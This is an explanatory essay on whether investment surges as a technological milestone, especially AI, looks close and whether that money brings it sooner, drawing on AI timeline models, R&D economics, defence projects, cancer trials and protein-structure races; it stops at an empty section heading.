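# Does investment surge as an AI milestone looks close, and does the money bring it sooner?

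## The claim and what would test it

Governments, companies and private investors often fund work towards a milestone, a stated technical goal whose arrival people can date, such as a finished genome, a smaller transistor, or an AI system able to do a given share of human work. Many writers on technology, and on AI especially, believe that investment surges when a milestone looks close and that the surge brings the milestone sooner. Investment in AI is now very large. Five American technology firms spent $381 billion in 2025 on capital expenditure (long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and the chips in them) and plan to spend about $755 billion in 2026, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). If the belief about surges is right, people may also get less warning time (the time between a sign they can recognise and the milestone's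 arrival) than a steady trend would suggest.

Both halves of the claim are partly right. Funders tend to spend more when they think a goal is near, though rivalry and ordinary commercial demand also influence them. The extra money usually brings the goal sooner if engineers can divide the remaining work among many teams and suppliers can deliver more equipment in time. It does little if the work depends on an idea that nobody has had yet. How much sooner the goal arrives is harder to estimate, because the answer depends on what one compares the surge with.

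### Two premises

The claim has two premises, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for the other. The spending premise is that perceived closeness, meaning how near funders believe the milestone is, raises spending. Their belief may be far from accurate. The speed premise is that extra spending brings the milestone forward. How far depends on the returns to research effort, meaning how much faster progress goes when research spending rises by a given proportion. If doubling the budget makes progress 50% faster, a surge brings the milestone much sooner, but if it makes progress only 5% faster, most of the money is wasted.

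Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, put the premises together more clearly than most. They discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI at least as capable as a person in every cognitive domain. They use "runway" for the period after researchers have made the key theoretical breakthroughs, when a massive engineering effort could finish the work. A government that recognizes a runway has a strong reason to spend on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program, each of which took about 0.4% of American GDP at its peak. That spending might shorten the wait for AGI from more than a decade to between three and a half and eight years.

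But a government can wrongly believe a goal is within reach. DARPA, the American defence research agency, spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which pursued something like AGI, and Levin and Maas think the agency misjudged its position. It spent more because the goal seemed close, but did not reach it. Levin and Maas explain this sort of failure through a problem's surface area, meaning how readily researchers can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. In 1932 nobody had yet broken the atomic bomb down into sub-problems such as isotope separation and metallurgy. They argue that even if the US government had put 40% of GDP into nuclear physics that year, it would probably still have had no bomb by 1935.

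Money could also speed up a milestone that does not look close enough to attract it. Levin and Maas allowed in 2020 that existing methods might already be enough for AGI, given far more computing power, and that governments had failed to notice. If so, a large budget would have brought AGI much sooner, but no surge came because AGI did not look close. Investment can also speed up progress when it rises for reasons that have little to do with closeness. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that AI firms may be spending out of fear that a rival will get there first, without having concluded that the milestone is imminent.

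### How money enters an AI forecast

A timeline model is a quantitative model that forecasts when an AI milestone will arrive. Early ones compared computers with the human brain, with mixed results. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would come in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. The best-known modern example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report, usually called Bio Anchors. Cotra used the brain and other biological quantities to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person. She also estimated how fast the computation available to developers was growing, and so when it would reach that amount.

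Forecasters count computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Researchers have found better algorithms since 2020, so each FLOP now achieves more. Forecasting models therefore track effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The idea predates Bio Anchors. Hernandez and Brown, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), estimated that effective compute in the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. Better algorithms accounted for a factor of about 25, and cheaper hardware and bigger budgets for a factor of 300,000.

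Tom Davidson's 2023 report on AI progress for the foundation Open Philanthropy sets out the accounting:

effective compute in the largest training run = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

Effective compute is the product of spending, hardware performance per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, so a tenfold budget does as much for a training run as a tenfold improvement in chips or algorithms. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) gives recent annual growth rates of 1.4-fold for hardware performance per dollar, 2.8-fold for algorithmic efficiency and about 3.6-fold for investment. At those rates, effective compute grows about 14-fold a year. If spending stayed flat, it would grow a little under fourfold. This comparison understates the effect of money, because developers also pay for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and chip companies pay for the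 research that makes chips cheaper.

Exogenous investment is spending that a model takes as given, such as spending that grows at a fixed rate. Endogenous investment responds to progress and expectations, so the modeller has to explain it inside the model. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the wider economy, treats investment as endogenous. Its investment responds to advances in AI, and building capacity quickly carries an extra cost. The Open Philanthropy model falls between the two. Its spending growth jumps at "wake-up", when AI's usefulness makes investors raise spending sharply. Davidson places wake-up at the point where AI could readily automate 6% of economic tasks, and concedes that he has not modelled the incentives behind the jump.

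A model can also include expectations without assuming that investment brings the milestone sooner. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households act on their beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive, but their actions don't change the date. The author grants that private research spending probably does change it.

### Sooner than what?

Anyone who claims that a surge brought a milestone forward is comparing the date it was reached with the date it would have been reached without the surge. People who disagree about what money achieves often make different assumptions about what would have happened otherwise.

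At the growth rates above, a milestone that needs a thousand times today's effective compute would arrive in about five years if spending stays at today's level, and in a little over two and a half if spending keeps growing 3.6-fold a year. Two forecasters with the same view of how AI works could therefore react differently to the surge. One who had assumed frozen spending would find that the surge cut the wait almost in half, while one who had expected the surge would have no reason to change the original forecast of about two and a half years.

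In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, estimated several inputs to Cotra's model. Hadshar found in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that using their estimates moves the median date from Cotra's 2020 estimate of 2050 to about 2090. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, while Cotra assumed $1 billion for 2025. They expected spending on such runs to double every 8.4 years, while Cotra assumed every 2.5. This difference in spending growth was the largest single source of the gap between the two dates, though hardware prices also contributed.

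The recent AI boom is a shock relative to the superforecasters' inputs and should make their date much earlier, but it is roughly what Cotra expected. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, explains that Cotra and Davidson more or less predicted the rush to build data centres. Their dates were too late mainly because algorithms improved by about 200% a year, while they had assumed about 30%.

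A baseline can also assume too much spending. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates when AI agents will reach a one-month time horizon, meaning that they have a 50% chance of completing a software task that takes a person a month of work. It calculates that they would reach it in 2029 if computing power kept growing at its 2018–2025 rate, and in 2033 on OpenAI's own projections, under which growth slows around 2028. Time horizons have since lengthened faster than the paper's trend, so its forecasts are out of date, but the comparison is still useful. OpenAI's computing power would keep growing every year, so the milestone would come sooner than under a frozen budget, but four years later than on the trend.

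Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how a predicted date changes under different investment scenarios. If forecasters give only a date, readers have to guess how much spending they assumed.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

Progress and money cause each other. Whitfill and colleagues show that OpenAI's computing power and the time horizon of its models rose along nearly parallel straight lines on a logarithmic scale from 2018 to 2025. This could happen because money drove progress, or because each impressive new model persuaded investors to pay for a larger one. To get better evidence of causation, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where the algorithms stay nearly the same and the amount of training compute varies. Time horizons rose with compute in a fairly regular way across about four orders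 of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. They do not regard this as decisive. The comparison also tests only whether more compute produces a better model, not whether a larger budget gets a whole industry to a milestone earlier.

The spending premise has the same problem. The firms that invest most in AI are often the ones that announce the nearest dates, so Sarma and colleagues warn against treating the firms' forecasts and budgets as independent confirmation of each other. Levin and Maas suggest that if a laboratory suddenly attracts far more money, outsiders should suspect that it has found a way to use the money well. That seems reasonable, but anyone who infers from spending that a milestone is close cannot then use the same spending to show that closeness raises investment.

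Sometimes a third factor both raises investment and brings the milestone sooner. If someone invents a machine that reads DNA ten times as fast, the finished genome looks closer, funders pay for more machines, and the genome arrives early. A historian who knows only the budget and the date will credit the budget, though the machine might have brought most of the gain at the old level of funding. A theoretical advance can have the same effect, since it gives researchers more ways to work on a problem and makes the goal look nearer. Wachter and Wachter explain the first stage of the AI boom without any approaching milestone. In their model, AI productivity jumps by a factor of about 2.7, and firms invest heavily because the data centres they could build are suddenly worth more.

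Some of the money may only raise prices. Progress needs chips, electricity and skilled people, and if their supply cannot grow, extra dollars bid up their prices. A project whose budget doubles while its inputs become 50% more expensive gets only a third more of them. The problem is worse for the largest sums because they have longer lead times, the delay between deciding to spend and having the result in use. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts lead time near zero for a laboratory that rents less than $30 million of chips, at one to two years for a $3 billion data centre, and at four to five years for a new leading-edge chip factory costing $300 billion. Davidson, in the Open Philanthropy report, was unsure whether hardware research could productively absorb a sudden flood of money. Wachter and Wachter treat the dollar figures as real quantities,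 reasoning that general inflation of 8–12% over 2024–2027 is small beside the rise in spending. That is reasonable for their purpose, but the speed premise depends on the prices of chips and engineers, which can rise much faster than prices in general.

### What would settle each premise

A good test of the premise that investment surges as a milestone looks close starts with a dated record of what funders believed, preferably one they did not write to attract investors. It then finds a time when outside news, such as an unexpected result from another laboratory, changed that belief, and checks whether budgets changed afterward. The test also has to rule out rivalry and demand as explanations. If spending follows what competitors spend or what customers pay, and does not change with beliefs about the milestone, the premise is doubtful.

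AI offers a small piece of evidence against the premise that investment surges as a milestone looks close. An investor writing as dcahn, in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, found it surprising that investment aimed at AGI kept growing while prominent figures were moving their dates back. Sarma and colleagues record two such changes from late 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his date from about 2027 to about 2030, and the researcher Andrej Karpathy described AGI as a decade away. This evidence is weak on its own, because the premise is about what the people who control the money believe, and neither man sets the budget at Microsoft or Amazon.

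Testing the premise that money brings a milestone sooner requires a change in funding that had nothing to do with progress. A legislature might cut a research budget in a recession, or a donor might leave a fortune to one laboratory and nothing to an equally good one. The test would compare the milestone's date with a forecast that was made before the change and stated its spending assumption. It would measure the change in machines and staff instead of dollars. The premise holds for that kind of work if the richer project pulls ahead, and fails if the date has not moved after the lead time has passed and the new machines are running. Such cases are rare because each milestone arrives only once. Most of the available evidence is historical, and the most useful histories are of projects that published a target date and a budget before the money surged.

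## Why spending on a project rises as its end nears

A firm that maximizes profit will usually spend more each year as a project nears completion, even if the work gets no easier and the reward gets no bigger. Grossman and Shapiro (1985) explained why in *Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs*, a working paper that the RAND Journal of Economics published the next year. Their theory supports the claim that spending rises as a milestone nears, but it cannot support the claim that the money brings the milestone sooner, because they assume that a firm that spends more makes faster progress.

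Some projects make measurable progress but yield no benefit until they are complete, such as developing a new product, constructing a building or writing a journal article. Most technological milestones fit this description fairly well. An unfinished bomb is useless, for example, although a partly sequenced genome has some uses.

### The model

A single firm wants a prize worth W. To win it, the firm must cover a distance L, in whatever units of progress suit the project. If it spends c a year, it advances at a speed of f(c) units a year. Spending has diminishing returns, so each extra dollar in a given year adds less speed than the one before. There may also be a start-up cost, a yearly sum below which the firm makes no progress at all. The firm discounts the future at a rate r, so it values a dollar less the longer it has to wait to receive or pay it. It chooses how much to spend at every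 moment, and therefore the finishing date T, to get the highest value of

We^(−rT) − the discounted sum of all spending up to T

A firm that has already fixed its finishing date only has to decide how to spread its spending. Without discounting, it would spend the same amount every year, because each extra dollar buys less progress in a year when the firm rushes. But a dollar paid later costs less in today's terms, so the firm can save money by moving some spending from the first year to the last, until the lost progress cancels the saving. At that point the progress that one more dollar buys, written f′(c), falls each year at the discount rate r. If r is 10%, a dollar next year is about 10% cheaper in today's terms, so the firm can accept about 10% less progress for it. Because returns diminish, an extra dollar buys less progress when the firm is spending more, so spending rises each year.

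The firm also has to choose the finishing date. If it finishes a moment sooner, it starts to earn a return on the prize, which is worth rW a year, and it no longer has to pay the running cost c. To finish sooner, though, it has to go faster just before the end, and the price of doing so is f(c)/f′(c). The firm has picked the right date when the gain equals the price:

rW + c = f(c)/f′(c), where c is spending at the finish

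If the discount rate r is zero, spending stays flat. Delaying spending doesn't make it cheaper, and the firm loses nothing by waiting for the prize, so it spends every year at whatever rate buys the most progress per dollar. If there is also no start-up cost, slower progress is always cheaper, so the firm would spend next to nothing each year and take almost forever to finish. Grossman and Shapiro note that every reason they find for varying effort over time depends on discounting. Their model does not include growing excitement near the end or investors who follow the crowd.

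### A worked example

Suppose that a firm spending c million dollars a year advances f(c) = √c units a year. A firm that spends $25 million a year advances 5 units a year, and one that spends $100 million advances 10, so a firm has to quadruple its budget to double its speed. Suppose also that the prize is worth $1,000 million, the discount rate is 10% and the distance is 50 units.

For this f, the price of finishing sooner, f(c)/f′(c), is 2c. The finishing condition becomes rW + c = 2c, so c = rW, and at the finish the firm spends $100 million a year and moves at 10 units a year. Before that, the rule about later dollars makes its speed grow by 10% a year and its spending by 20% a year, both compounded continuously. With such growth, the distance covered equals the increase in speed divided by r. To cover 50 units, the firm must therefore gain 5 units a year of speed, so it starts at 5 units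 a year, spending $25 million a year. Speed growing at 10% a year doubles in 6.9 years, which is how long the project takes.

An extra $1 million buys a tenth of a unit at the start and a twentieth at the end, but a dollar that the firm pays 6.9 years from now costs half as much in today's terms. Measured in today's dollars, extra spending therefore buys the same amount at either time.

Someone who assumed the budget would stay at its opening $25 million would forecast 10 years to the milestone. Because spending rises, the firm reaches it about three years sooner. The firm intended the whole rise from the first day, so the milestone arrives no earlier than in its own plan. The firm takes about 4.1 years to cover the first half of the distance and 2.9 to cover the second, which affects how much notice outsiders get.

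The firm saves little by letting its spending rise. It could finish in the same 6.9 years by spending $52 million every year. That would total $361 million, less than the $375 million the rising plan costs, but the firm would pay more of it early. In present value, the flat plan costs $260 million and the rising plan $250 million, a saving of 4%. A firm that finds it hard to hire or build quickly might well give up that 4% to keep its budget steady. The theory clearly favors rising spending, but the incentive is weak, at least in this case.

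Now suppose that on the first day a breakthrough shows that only 30 units remain. The firm raises its initial spending from $25 million to $49 million a year and finishes in 3.6 years instead of 6.9. If it had kept to its old spending plan, it would have finished in 4.7 years. The breakthrough therefore saves 2.2 years, two-thirds of the time saved, and the extra spending saves another 1.1. Total spending also falls, from $375 million to $255 million, because the firm spends at the higher rate for less time.

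The same rules give the firm's response to other kinds of news on the first day:

| News | Opening spending ($m a year) | Spending at the finish ($m a year) | Years to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (50 units, $1,000m prize) | 25 | 100 | 6.9 |
| Only 30 units remain | 49 | 100 | 3.6 |
| 70 units remain | 9 | 100 | 12.0 |
| 100 units remain | 0 | – | never |
| 50 units remain, but the prize is worth $1,440m | 49 | 144 | 5.4 |

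The last row makes the spending premise harder to test. The firm raises its opening budget by the same amount whether it learns that the prize is worth 44% more than it thought or that 20 of the 50 units are no longer needed. An outsider who sees a budget jump from $25 million to $49 million cannot tell from that alone whether the firm thinks the goal is nearer or more valuable.

A more impatient firm raises its spending more steeply. At a discount rate of 20%, spending would start at $17 million, end at $200 million and take 6.1 years to complete the project. At 35%, it would start at only $1.5 million, end at $350 million and take 7.8 years. Impatience makes the firm want the prize sooner but also makes it reluctant to pay for it now, and Grossman and Shapiro show that either effect can be stronger. If investors demand very high returns, a steep rise in spending does not necessarily mean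 an early finish.

### When the firm does not know the distance

Few people who chase a milestone know how far off it is. Grossman and Shapiro therefore let L be uncertain, while still assuming that the firm knows how much progress its money buys. As it advances without reaching the prize, the firm learns something about what is left. Call V the current value of the project, meaning the profit the firm can expect from this point on, in today's terms. Grossman and Shapiro find that at every stage the best level of spending satisfies

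rV = f(c)/f′(c) − c

This is the finishing condition with the project's current value, V, in place of the prize. Spending rises and falls with V. Under the square-root rule, c = rV, so each year the firm spends a tenth of what the project is worth. In the first example, the project is worth $250 million on the first day, when the firm spends $25 million a year, and $1,000 million at the finish, when it spends $100 million a year.

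Whether a project's value rises as work proceeds depends on the hazard rate, the chance that the next unit of progress will finish the project, given that no earlier one did. If the hazard rate keeps rising, each failure makes researchers more confident that success is close, so spending rises throughout. If the rate is constant, the firm learns nothing from a failure and spending stays flat. In either case, the firm never quits. But researchers often try their most promising ideas first. If those fail, the hazard rate drops, and the firm may cut its spending or abandon the project. It may start cutting before the rate drops, because it expects the drop.

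The simplest case is a single decisive experiment. Suppose the firm has to cover 50 units to run it. The experiment has an even chance of delivering the prize, and if it fails, another 30 units will remain. Just before the result, the project is worth $745 million, the average of the $1,000 million prize and the $490 million value of a project with 30 units left. Over 8.7 years the firm raises spending from $13 million to about $75 million a year. If the experiment fails, it cuts spending at once to $49 million and then builds up again to $100 million. The firm makes this cut of a third even though it is closer to the prize than ever, because the prize is further away than it had hoped. Grossman and Shapiro call this drop a "disappointment effect".

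Uncertainty can also attract money to a project that would otherwise get none. In the example, nobody would start a project that certainly needed 100 units of work. But if the project were equally likely to need 20 units or 180, which is still 100 on average, the firm would start in case it needed only 20. It would spend $26 million a year at first, raise that to $50 million over 3.3 years, and stop entirely if it had not succeeded by then. Grossman and Shapiro prove that a firm that cares only about expected profit always prefers a project of uncertain difficulty to one that certainly needs the average amount of work. To an outsider, a sensible gamble of this kind that failed would look much like a foolish surge followed by a collapse.

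In another version of the model, the firm must complete a series of equally hard tasks in order. It knows which tasks remain but not how long each will take, and its spending affects only the chance of completing the current one. After a day without success, the same tasks remain, so the firm keeps its spending the same. It raises spending each time it completes a task.

The firm in all these versions has no competitors. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, added a competitor and found that the leader spends more than the follower, and that both spend more if the follower catches up. The firm can also change its budget overnight, which a company could not do if it first had to build a chip factory or a data centre. Such delays would probably smooth out the jumps and drops, and would give a firm a reason to raise its spending earlier.

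### Defence contractors and aircraft

Lichtenberg (1988), in *IR&D Project Data and Theories of R&D Investment*, tested the theory on projects that American defence contractors ran on their own initiative. The Defense Department reimbursed part of the cost of such work, and in return it required a report on every project. Each report gave the starting date, the professional staff time that the firm had used so far, and the staff time that it planned to use in the next year. From these Lichtenberg computed a ratio, R, for every continuing project:

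R = planned staff time next year ÷ average staff time per year so far

If firms increase their effort as a project proceeds, R should usually be above 1. The average was 1.30, so firms planned to put in 30% more effort in the coming year than they had averaged to date. The figures for planned and past effort come from the same report, so errors in matching reports could not distort the ratio.

The 30% figure is too high. Lichtenberg calculated it after discarding every project with a ratio above 4, about a tenth of the sample, because a few enormous values, some of them possibly errors, would have dominated the average. With those projects included, the average was 2.58. The median, which is much less sensitive to extremes, was 1.21 for the full sample and between 1.13 and 1.18 for the various types of project in the trimmed one. Lichtenberg also found that firms' plans overstated what they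 later did by about 14% on average. Firms may have planned generously because the department used the reports to judge how much of the cost to reimburse. Correcting for the overstatement removes about half of the 30%. If the overstatement was the same for the typical project, the typical increase was between zero and about 6%.

The data may also understate the rise, because the reports covered only staff time and a project probably needs more equipment and materials as it nears completion. Lichtenberg considered the test demanding for that reason. On balance, the data support a modest rise but do not show what caused it. A project that starts with one engineer and adds a second when the design is ready would have a high ratio even if nobody thought about discounting or how close the project was to completion.

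The theory's predictions were less accurate for uncertain projects. A firm that is unsure how hard a project is will sometimes get bad news and cut back, so Lichtenberg expected spending to be flatter for basic research than for development. He measured uncertainty by how far projects strayed from their planned length, and it was greater for basic research. But the average spending ratio was 1.30 for both. Studies to formulate new concepts were nearly as unpredictable as basic research, yet their ratio was higher, at 1.39. Perhaps bad news is rarer than the theory suggests, or perhaps firms stop reporting projects they lose faith in, so the projects still reported are mostly ones that went well.

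These projects were also tiny. A typical completed one lasted 1.4 years and employed about one professional full-time, which is far smaller than sequencing a genome or building a fleet of data centres. Big programmes do not seem to follow the same pattern. Brown (2015), in *Accuracy of Time Phasing Aircraft Development using the Continuous Distribution Function*, studied 26 American military aircraft programmes, from the award of the main development contract to the date when the first aircraft were ready for service. On average they had spent 56% of their money by the middle of the schedule, and those that began in 1985 or later had spent 63%. In the worked example, the firm would have spent only a third of its money by then.

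The aircraft figures count against the idea that spending always climbs until a project ends, but less so if the milestone is first flight. Earlier research that Brown reviews put peak spending at or slightly before first flight, and in Brown's own data, programmes that flew later in their schedules also spent their money later. Spending may therefore rise towards first flight and fall during the testing and corrections that follow. A flight-test programme can probably use only so many engineers, whereas Grossman and Shapiro assume that a dollar buys the same progress at every stage. Politics also affects spending. Brown quotes a complaint in a 2010 Pentagon memorandum that programmes competing for money usually settle into nearly level annual budgets, whatever the work requires.

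### Cancer trials

The model also implies that if two projects offer the same prize, the firm should spend less per year on the one that is further from completion. Lichtenberg's data are mixed on this point. Projects that lasted 10% longer used about 1% less staff time per year in development but nearly 3% more in basic research. However, Lichtenberg had no measure of the prize, and firms may accept a long project because its prize is large.

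Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, study cancer drugs, where the length of the wait is easier to separate from the value of the goal. American regulators usually approve a cancer drug only if a trial shows that it helps patients live longer. Researchers can learn this quickly when patients have little time left, but have to wait when most will survive for many years. The paper compares two prostate cancer trials that reported in 2011. The one on patients whose cancer had spread took 3 years, and the one on patients with localized cancer took 18.

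One study took cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 in a National Cancer Institute registry and sorted the eligible patients into 201 groups by the type of cancer and how far it had spread. It compared the number of trials for each group with the group's five-year survival rate, which stood in for how long trials take to show results. A group whose survival rate was 10 percentage points higher had 8.7% fewer trials. The pattern held after adjusting for the number of patients and the years of life lost to the disease.

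That comparison could mislead, because scientists may have fewer good ideas about early cancers, or patients may want treatment less urgently. Budish and colleagues therefore looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, for which regulators accept blood-cell counts and similar measures as evidence that a drug works. Those results are available long before researchers could count deaths. These blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers with similar survival rates, or roughly 60% to 80% more after adjusting for market size. Among blood cancers, the number of trials did not fall as survival rose.

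At very low survival rates, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials. If blood cancers attracted more trials simply because they are easier to study, they should have had more even there, where patients die quickly and the shortcut saves little time. The blood cancer comparison is a stronger test than Lichtenberg's because the wait is shorter for a reason that has little to do with how much firms had already spent. However, it still relies on a lasting difference between diseases rather than a rule change that would allow a before-and-after comparison.

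From this comparison, Budish and colleagues estimate that cutting the wait by one year raises research investment by between 7% and 23%. In the worked example, news that shortens the project raises opening spending by about 22% for each year cut from the wait, near the top of their range. This agreement is weak evidence, since the 22% follows from a 10% discount rate and a square-root rule chosen only as illustrations, but it does suggest that a response of this size is not an unusual prediction.

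Patents explain part of the response, and that part would not carry over to every milestone. Drug companies usually file for a patent before trials begin, and the patent then lasts 20 years, so a company loses a year of protected sales for each extra year of testing. Public funders don't have this concern, and they reacted less. For every 10-point rise in survival, the number of publicly funded trials fell by 8.6%, and the number of private ones by a further 4.4%. Budish and colleagues cannot say how much of that extra drop is due to patents and how much to companies' impatience. But public funders also ran fewer trials where the wait was long, so patents are not the whole explanation.

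The cancer research gives good evidence that funders, choosing among many possible projects, put more into those that will pay off sooner. If that holds elsewhere, a field should attract more projects when its goals come to look closer. But it doesn't show whether spending on a single project rises as its end nears. Budish and colleagues count trials instead of dollars, and they do not follow any project from year to year. Their model also treats the cost of developing a drug as a single payment on the day of the invention, deliberately leaving out the way firms release money in stages. A company could prefer short trials to long ones and still spend the same amount in every year of each trial.

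## Rivals and the choice to wait

Unlike the lone firm in Grossman and Shapiro's model, most real projects have competitors and use tools that get better or cheaper over time. Celera raced a public project to sequence the human genome, and AI firms now compete with one another while the chips they buy improve every year. Either a rival or improving tools can make spending rise late in a project, and an outsider could easily mistake that rise for excitement that the goal is near.

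### A race with two stages

Grossman and Shapiro's paper on competition analyses a race between two firms for one prize. The first firm to complete two equally hard stages wins it, and the other gets nothing. Nobody knows how long a stage will take. A firm that spends more has a better chance of finishing its current stage on any given day, but each extra dollar raises that chance by less, and past spending on an unfinished stage doesn't raise it at all. Each firm also pays a running cost unless it quits, and sees at once when its rival completes a stage.

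Each firm sets its spending by comparing the cost of a slightly better chance with what a breakthrough would gain it:

c′(p) = the project's value after a breakthrough − its value now

Here p is the chance of a breakthrough per unit of time, and c′(p) is the cost of raising that chance a little. When a rival works harder, a firm's unfinished project is worth less, so the firm gains more by finishing its stage. Each firm therefore spends more when its rival does.

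The leader spends more than the follower. If the follower draws level, both spend more, because the leader then has more to lose and the follower has more to win.

The single-firm example can be adapted to show the size of these effects. Suppose that the prize is again worth $1,000 million, the discount rate is 10%, and a firm must quadruple its budget to double its chance of a breakthrough. There is no running cost, and $125 million a year buys an average of one breakthrough every two years. The firms then spend the following amounts, in millions of dollars a year:

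| State of the race | Firm A | Firm B | A firm in A's position with no rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has finished the first stage | 62 | 62 | 37 |
| Only A has finished it | 110 | 31 | 64 |
| Both have finished it | 242 | 242 | 64 |

When B catches up, A more than doubles its spending, although A has as much work left as before. Someone who saw only A's budget might conclude that A had made a discovery.

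Competition also brings the prize sooner in this example, in 3.1 years on average instead of the 6.5 a lone firm would take. Most of the gain comes from having a second laboratory that might succeed first. If two firms ignored each other and each spent what a lone firm would, the first would finish in 4.0 years on average, so rivalry itself saves only about one year. The two rivals together spend about $490 million on average, against $315 million for the lone firm. The time savings all depend on the assumption that a bigger budget raises the chance of success.

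The theory doesn't settle what happens when one firm first pulls ahead. The leader is closer to the prize, which encourages it to spend more, but it also faces a weaker rival, which lets it spend less. In most of Grossman and Shapiro's simulations, the leader speeds up and the follower slows down. The follower may quit, especially if the running cost is high or the prize is small. They never found a follower that spent more after falling behind, though they constructed a special case in which this happens.

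### A race that only one firm runs

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, by contrast, Harris and Vickers (1985) found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. In their model, two firms take turns to pay for progress, each payment moves a firm a known distance towards the finish, and both firms can see everything.

The argument works backwards from the finish. Suppose one firm can finish with a single payment smaller than the prize, and its rival cannot. The rival has no chance of winning, because if it moved close enough to threaten, the firm would finish on its next turn. The rival therefore spends nothing, and the firm can finish at its own pace. A firm is also safe if it can afford to reach such a position in one move and its rival cannot. Harris and Vickers repeat this reasoning back to the start.

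If a firm has 50 units to cover, as in the earlier single-firm example, and an otherwise identical rival has 51, the rival gives up on the first day, provided turns are short enough. The firm then spends as it would alone and still takes 6.9 years. Rivalry matters only if the two start so close together that whichever moves first can settle the race. That firm makes one unusually large payment to get safely ahead, then spends as if alone.

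In the full model in his thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure*, Vickers (1985) shows that a firm farther from the finish can still win because it values the prize more, is more patient or makes progress more cheaply. If both firms have the same discount rate and must quadruple spending to double their speed, a firm that values the prize four times as highly as its rival can win from almost twice as far away.

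The two theories disagree mainly because of how they treat luck. In Harris and Vickers's race, the follower knows that the leader can beat any effort it could afford. In Grossman and Shapiro's, the leader might get stuck, so the follower often has reason to continue. Whether the firms take turns seems to matter less. Vickers describes a model by Fudenberg and colleagues in which progress is certain but both firms move at once, and a follower two or more steps behind still drops out. Harris and Vickers added luck to their own approach in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) and found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap narrows, much as in Grossman and Shapiro's race. Few firms chasing a hard technical goal know exactly what their money will buy, so the models with luck are probably the better guide.

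Even in those models, getting closer to the goal does not always raise spending. Vickers calculated effort in a race with three uncertain stages and no discounting, where beating the rival is the only reason to hurry. A firm with two stages left, whose rival has three, spends heavily. If it then completes another stage while the rival makes no progress, it cuts its spending by about 70% because the rival is no longer a serious threat.

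Rivalry can even stop a project. In another of Vickers's models, in which luck plays no part, an established firm wants only to keep a newcomer from winning a patent. If the established firm is well enough placed, the newcomer knows it would lose and does not try. The established firm then has no reason to try either, so neither spends anything and the invention never arrives, even if the newcomer would have pursued it without a rival.

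### Scientists who race to publish

The firms in these models can see each other's progress, but real competitors often cannot. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied a more secretive race, among biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first scientists to publish a structure get most of the credit. Biologists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records dates and scores each structure for precision and fit to the experimental data.

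Hill and Stein studied how a project's importance affects the way scientists carry it out. They measured a protein structure's potential by predicting how it would rank for citations in the three years after publication. The prediction used only facts scientists could know beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it comes from and how many papers others had already written about it. It explains about 18% of the variation in actual ranks, so it is a rough measure.

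They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential structures were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race, meaning that a second team had already submitted the same structure when the winner's became public. About 6% of low-potential structures were in a race, so this is an increase of more than 60%. Teams finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months, or 11%, faster, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

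Important proteins might be harder to solve. Adjusting for protein size barely changed the results, but size is only one part of difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore looked at publicly funded groups whose mission is to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish only about a fifth of their structures, so they should care less about being first. The quality of their structures also fell as potential rose, but less steeply than other scientists' did. If competition explains this difference, it speeds up work on high-potential structures by over four months and lowers their quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

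A survey experiment also suggests that scientists plan to finish sooner when they expect a rival. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Those told that a rival was very likely said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that a rival was unlikely. Random assignment to the two versions strengthens the comparison, but only 309 of about 3,000 scientists replied, and people do not always do what they say they would.

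This is good evidence that rivalry makes people hurry, but it isn't evidence that spending rises as a result gets closer. Potential measures how valuable a result is, not how close it is. Each team also didn't spend much more on the most promising structures, which had about 4.75 authors on average, compared with about 4.5 for the least promising. Instead, more teams entered, and each saved time partly by taking less care.

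Competition probably brought the milestone forward by a few months if any published structure counts, but it may have delayed the milestone if the structure must be precise enough for designing drugs. About 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories miss a commonly proposed threshold for that purpose. When scientists did improve a structure, the first improvement came 3.1 years later on average, and they usually had to repeat the whole experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

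### Waiting for better tools

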